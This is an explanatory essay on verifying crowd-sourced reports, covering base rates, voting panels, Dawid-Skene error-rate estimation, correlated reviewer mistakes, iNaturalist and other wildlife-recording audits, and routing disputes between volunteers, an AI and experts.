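Suppose 10,000 reports arrive and 2 per cent of them are true. A typical reviewer accepts 80 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones. This reviewer would accept 160 of the 200 true reports and 980 of the 9,800 false ones. Only 14 per cent of the accepted reports would be true, even though the reviewer is reasonably good, because there are 49 false reports for every true one.

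Now suppose five reviewers judge each report independently, and the organiser accepts a report if at least three of them do. The chance of accepting a true report is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.942,$$

and the same sum with 0.1 and 0.9 gives about 0.0086 for a false one. The panel therefore accepts about 188 true reports and 84 false ones, so 69 per cent of the accepted reports are true. Experts have about 270 reports to check instead of 10,000. At five minutes each, that takes 23 hours instead of 833.

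Five reviews of every report would require 50,000 judgements. The organiser can reduce that to about 33,000, without changing any verdict, by ending the review of each report as soon as three reviewers agree.

The calculation assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that 3 per cent of the false reports are misleading enough to fool 90 per cent of reviewers, perhaps because they include real photographs of collapsed buildings from a different earthquake. If the average reviewer still accepts 10 per cent of all false reports, each reviewer is as accurate as before. But the panel now accepts about 328 false reports, most of them misleading ones, and only about 37 per cent of the accepted reports are true.

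More reviewers would barely help. Even an unlimited number would accept all 294 misleading reports along with the 200 true ones, so only 40 per cent of the accepted reports would be true. To do better, somebody has to look for evidence the reviewers don't have, such as where a photograph first appeared.

### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

Reviewers differ in skill, but an organiser who wants to give the better ones more weight may not know which past reports were true. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a method, developed for medical records, that estimates each person's error rates when the correct answers are unknown.

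The method works by using how often people agree. In a simple version, reviewers A, B and C are right with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, whether a report is true or false. Let $d_{AB}$ be the share of reports on which A and B agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent,

$$d_{AB} = (2p_A-1)(2p_B-1).$$

The other two pairs give similar equations, and solving the three together gives

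$$2p_A-1 = \sqrt{\frac{d_{AB}\,d_{AC}}{d_{BC}}}.$$

Suppose A and B agree on 74 per cent of reports, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $(2p_A - 1)^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $2p_A - 1$ is 0.8 and A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C, without anyone checking a report. The negative square root fits the data equally well and would mean that all three are usually wrong, so the organiser has to assume that they are usually right.

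The full method estimates reviewers' error rates separately for true and false reports. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes its two alternating steps. The first calculates the probability that each report is true from the current error-rate estimates. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates and the base rate. A computer can start from the majority vote and repeat the steps until the estimates barely change.

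In the first step, each vote changes the odds that a report is true. If a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 8 and a rejection multiplies them by about 0.22. If 2 per cent of reports are true, a report that three of five such reviewers accept has a 34 per cent chance of being true, while one that four accept has a 95 per cent chance. A simple majority vote would accept both reports.

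*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) reports that three reviewers who do better than chance are enough for the method to work, provided that their errors are independent among true reports and among false ones. In a simulation with three annotators per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7 per cent of the correct labels and a majority vote 85.4 per cent. The gap was wider in another simulation, where annotators' error rates depended on the true category: 88.1 against 79.4 per cent. But simulated annotators share misconceptions only if the simulation is programmed to include them.

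The method can go badly wrong when reviewers share mistakes. Suppose A, B and C are each right 80 per cent of the time, but B and C always give the same answer, perhaps because they learned from the same guide. A agrees with each of them on 68 per cent of reports, while B and C agree on all reports. The formula then implies that B and C are never wrong and that A is right only 68 per cent of the time. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which make related errors. In that example, assuming the judges' errors are independent leads to the less likely answer, even when the method starts with each judge's correct error rates.

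An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each report is. This helps with blurry photographs that split the reviewers, but not with misleading ones. If all the reviewers accept a false report, their answers look the same as for an obviously true one.

Reviewers also need to judge enough reports for anyone to estimate their reliability. Baker (2024), in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, found that information about individual observers made almost no difference to the accuracy of checks on wildlife records, because most observers had contributed so few records. It is probably best to have experts check a random sample of reports and to score at least the reviewers who judge the most reports against those answers.

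### How wildlife recorders check sightings

Wildlife recording schemes have dealt with this problem for decades. *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (Baker, Drury and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 259 schemes in which volunteers record plants and animals, and identified how 142 of them check records. Experts checked records in 118 schemes, the community of volunteers in 24 and software in 14. Every scheme that used software also used another method for some of its records.

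The software usually acts as a filter, flagging a record for an expert to check if the species is rare, the place or date is unusual, or the observer counted an unusually large number of animals. The bird-recording website eBird works roughly like this. A filter can save experts a lot of time, but a species that is spreading into a new area will look like a mistake unless someone updates the rules.

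Baker and colleagues recommend that software or volunteers handle most records and that experts check the flagged ones, especially records of species that are rare, invasive, new to the scheme, or outside their normal range. Having experts check every record causes delays, and some regions have too few experts. Projects that track disease-carrying mosquitoes still rely mainly on experts. In *The role of citizen science in mosquito-borne disease surveillance and control*, experts led the checking in 33 of 61 studies, and only three studies relied entirely on software.

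The website iNaturalist relies on its community instead. People upload photographs or sound recordings, and other users suggest what the organism is. A record can become "Research Grade" once it has at least two identifications and more than two-thirds of them agree, according to Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*. Experts' opinions get no extra weight. Users can see earlier identifications, so matching identifications are not necessarily independent.

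iNaturalist audits its records by drawing random samples and asking experienced users to check them. By May 2024 it had checked 22,000 records in four rounds, including 12,464 that were Research Grade (iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024)). About 95 per cent of the Research Grade records were correct in the latest round. In the second round, the figures were 97 per cent for Research Grade records and 79 per cent for those still waiting for agreement. The remainder includes records that nobody could confirm as well as errors. In a more recent audit that Callaghan and colleagues cite, 1 per cent of Research Grade records were wrong and 8 per cent were uncertain.

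These audits may miss errors that the whole community makes. The checkers were other iNaturalist users, who could see the existing answers and needed as few as three useful identifications of the same species or group to qualify. A study of plants in Western Australia is better evidence, because its 52 experts included professional taxonomists and herbarium curators. They found that 97 per cent of about 3,500 Research Grade records were correct, according to a forum post by one of the researchers, *The value of expert identification blitzes*. But they left many records of difficult groups, such as wattles, unreviewed, which probably raised the figure.

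Wildlife records are also easier to sort than the 10,000 reports in the example, because most are right. Baker found that volunteers' identifications were generally at least 90 per cent accurate before anyone checked them. If 90 per cent of reports are true, the reviewer whose acceptances were right 14 per cent of the time in the example will accept reports correctly about 99 per cent of the time. Copying iNaturalist's rule would therefore be a mistake for a service that receives mostly false reports. If 2 per cent of reports are true, a report accepted by both of two independent reviewers has only a 57 per cent chance of being true.

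Accuracy is also much lower than average for some species. In its third audit, iNaturalist (2024) found that only 81 per cent of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a confidence interval from 68 to 91 per cent. Users discussing the 2026 audit in *Accuracy Experiment* note that species with 100 or fewer records had the lowest accuracy. As with the hyenas in the Serengeti, a few misidentified records of a common species can outnumber the real records of a rare one. Unchecked records therefore tend to overstate rare species and understate common ones, according to *Using Bumble Bee Watch to investigate the accuracy and perception*.

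Skilled observers don't necessarily avoid this problem. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science* describes one study in which skilled observers reported more false sightings of rare species than others did, and another that found no difference by skill.

How much the errors matter depends on what the records are for. When Baker added simulated errors to records of British butterflies, estimates for widespread species changed little. For species with small ranges, the errors tended to exaggerate the area the species occupied, which distorted estimates of how much of their range was protected. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for it, but *Citizen science is a vital partnership for invasive alien species management* notes that this works better for large-scale patterns than for detecting an invasion early. A pest inspector who knows that 10 per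 cent of records are wrong still doesn't know whether to visit a particular garden.

### Sending disagreements to experts

A report probably deserves a closer look when reviewers disagree about it, as was the case with the Serengeti photographs. In the original example with independent errors, the panel of five wrongly rejects about 12 of the 200 true reports, and about 10 of those have exactly two votes in favour. So do 714 false reports. Experts who checked every report with two votes would find one true report for every 71 they read. That is worth doing if the reports concern trapped families, but probably not if they concern common birds.

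The hybrid confirmation tree, which calls in a second person only when a person and an AI disagree, is a cheaper way to find disputed cases. Berger and colleagues show that, with independent errors, the average number of people it needs per case is

$$2 - \left[p_H p_M + (1-p_H)(1-p_M)\right],$$

where $p_H$ and $p_M$ are the accuracies of the people and the AI. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, that is 1.38 people. A majority vote of three that stops when the first two agree needs 2.42.

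For public reports, the first person could be a volunteer and the second an expert. Suppose the volunteer and the AI each accept 80 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones, and their errors are independent. They would sort the 10,000 reports as follows.

| Volunteer and AI | Reports | True reports among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 7,946 | 8 |
| Disagree | 1,828 | 64 |
| Both accept | 226 | 128 |

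The organiser can fairly safely set aside the reports that both reject. But the tree would also accept, without an expert check, the 226 reports that both accept, and 98 of those are false. When true reports are rare, an expert should check these as well as the disagreements, a total of 2,054 reports. This is far more expert work than the 270 reports from the panel of five, but it needs only 10,000 volunteer judgements instead of 33,000.

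The organiser can also adjust how readily the AI accepts reports. Berger and colleagues explain that if the AI accepts everything, the tree rejects a case only when both people reject it, and if the AI rejects everything, the tree accepts a case only when both people accept it. An emergency service should probably use a lenient setting, because missing a real emergency is much worse than checking a false one.

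This routing works less well if the AI makes the same mistakes as people, since they will then agree on wrong answers. It also depends on the expert being better than the AI at settling disputes. Since the AI alone beat the tree in all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets, an organiser should check that this is true before paying for expert decisions.

Allen and colleagues warn against relying on a single fact-checker to certify that a story is true, because their three professionals gave three different verdicts on 8.7 per cent of the articles. When experts disagree like this, it may be more honest to label a story "unresolved" than to adopt the first available expert's verdict.

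### Checking what everyone agrees on

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the reviewers make. The table shows how many of the reports accepted by the earlier panel of five are true, first if all errors are independent and then if 3 per cent of the false reports are misleading.

| Reviewers who accept | True, if errors are independent | True, with misleading reports |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 34% | 42% |
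| Four | 95% | 46% |
| Five | 99.9% | 27% |

When some reports are misleading, the reports that all five reviewers accept are the least reliable of the three groups. Of the reviewers, 80 per cent accept a true report and 90 per cent accept a misleading one, so misleading reports are more likely to get every vote. An organiser who sent only split decisions to experts would publish about 174 false reports that all five reviewers had accepted.

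A small random check would reveal a problem this large. If an expert checked ten of the unanimously accepted reports, about seven would be false. Detecting smaller error rates requires larger samples. If $n$ random checks find no errors, the organiser can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below $3/n$, so showing that fewer than 1 per cent of reports are wrong takes about 300 checks with no errors. The sample has to be random, because the error rate among reports that look suspicious to an expert may differ from the rate among all reports.

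Experts should also check a sample of rejected reports. This might show that reviewers are rejecting every message in a dialect they don't understand, though it will rarely turn up the few true reports among thousands of false ones.

A simple random sample contains few rare cases. In its first audit, iNaturalist checked only six Research Grade records of fungi, and the confidence interval for their accuracy ran from 36 to 100 per cent. After four rounds, the samples of rare species were still too small for confident estimates, and iNaturalist concluded that it would probably have to sample those species deliberately.

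If experts check a larger share of the rare-species records than of the common ones, the organiser has to weight the results to estimate the error rate for the whole collection. Suppose 9,900 records are of common species and 100 are of rare ones, and experts check 200 common records and all the rare ones. If they find errors in 2 per cent of the common records they check and 30 per cent of the rare ones, about 11 per cent of the checked records are wrong, but the error rate for the whole collection is about 2.3 per cent.

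An audit is also much less useful if the experts know what the crowd decided. Berger and colleagues model dependence between judges by assuming that one sometimes copies another and otherwise decides independently. Suppose reviewers unanimously accept 100 reports, of which ten are false, and an expert working independently would catch 95 per cent of the false ones. An expert who copies the reviewers 30 per cent of the time will catch only six or seven of the ten. The audit will then overstate the crowd's accuracy, because the copied verdicts will look like independent confirmation.

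iNaturalist acknowledges this weakness in its own audits. The people checking records disagreed with each other in only 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of cases, but they could see each other's answers, so the real rate of disagreement may be higher.

Experts should therefore see the photograph, the location and any other evidence, but not the votes. Even then, they can guess how the reviewers voted if they receive only disputed reports. Mixing the disputed reports with the random sample makes this harder. Once the experts have recorded an answer, they can see the reviewers' votes and reasons and revise it, since a reviewer may have noticed something they missed. The organiser should keep both answers and measure the crowd's accuracy against the first.
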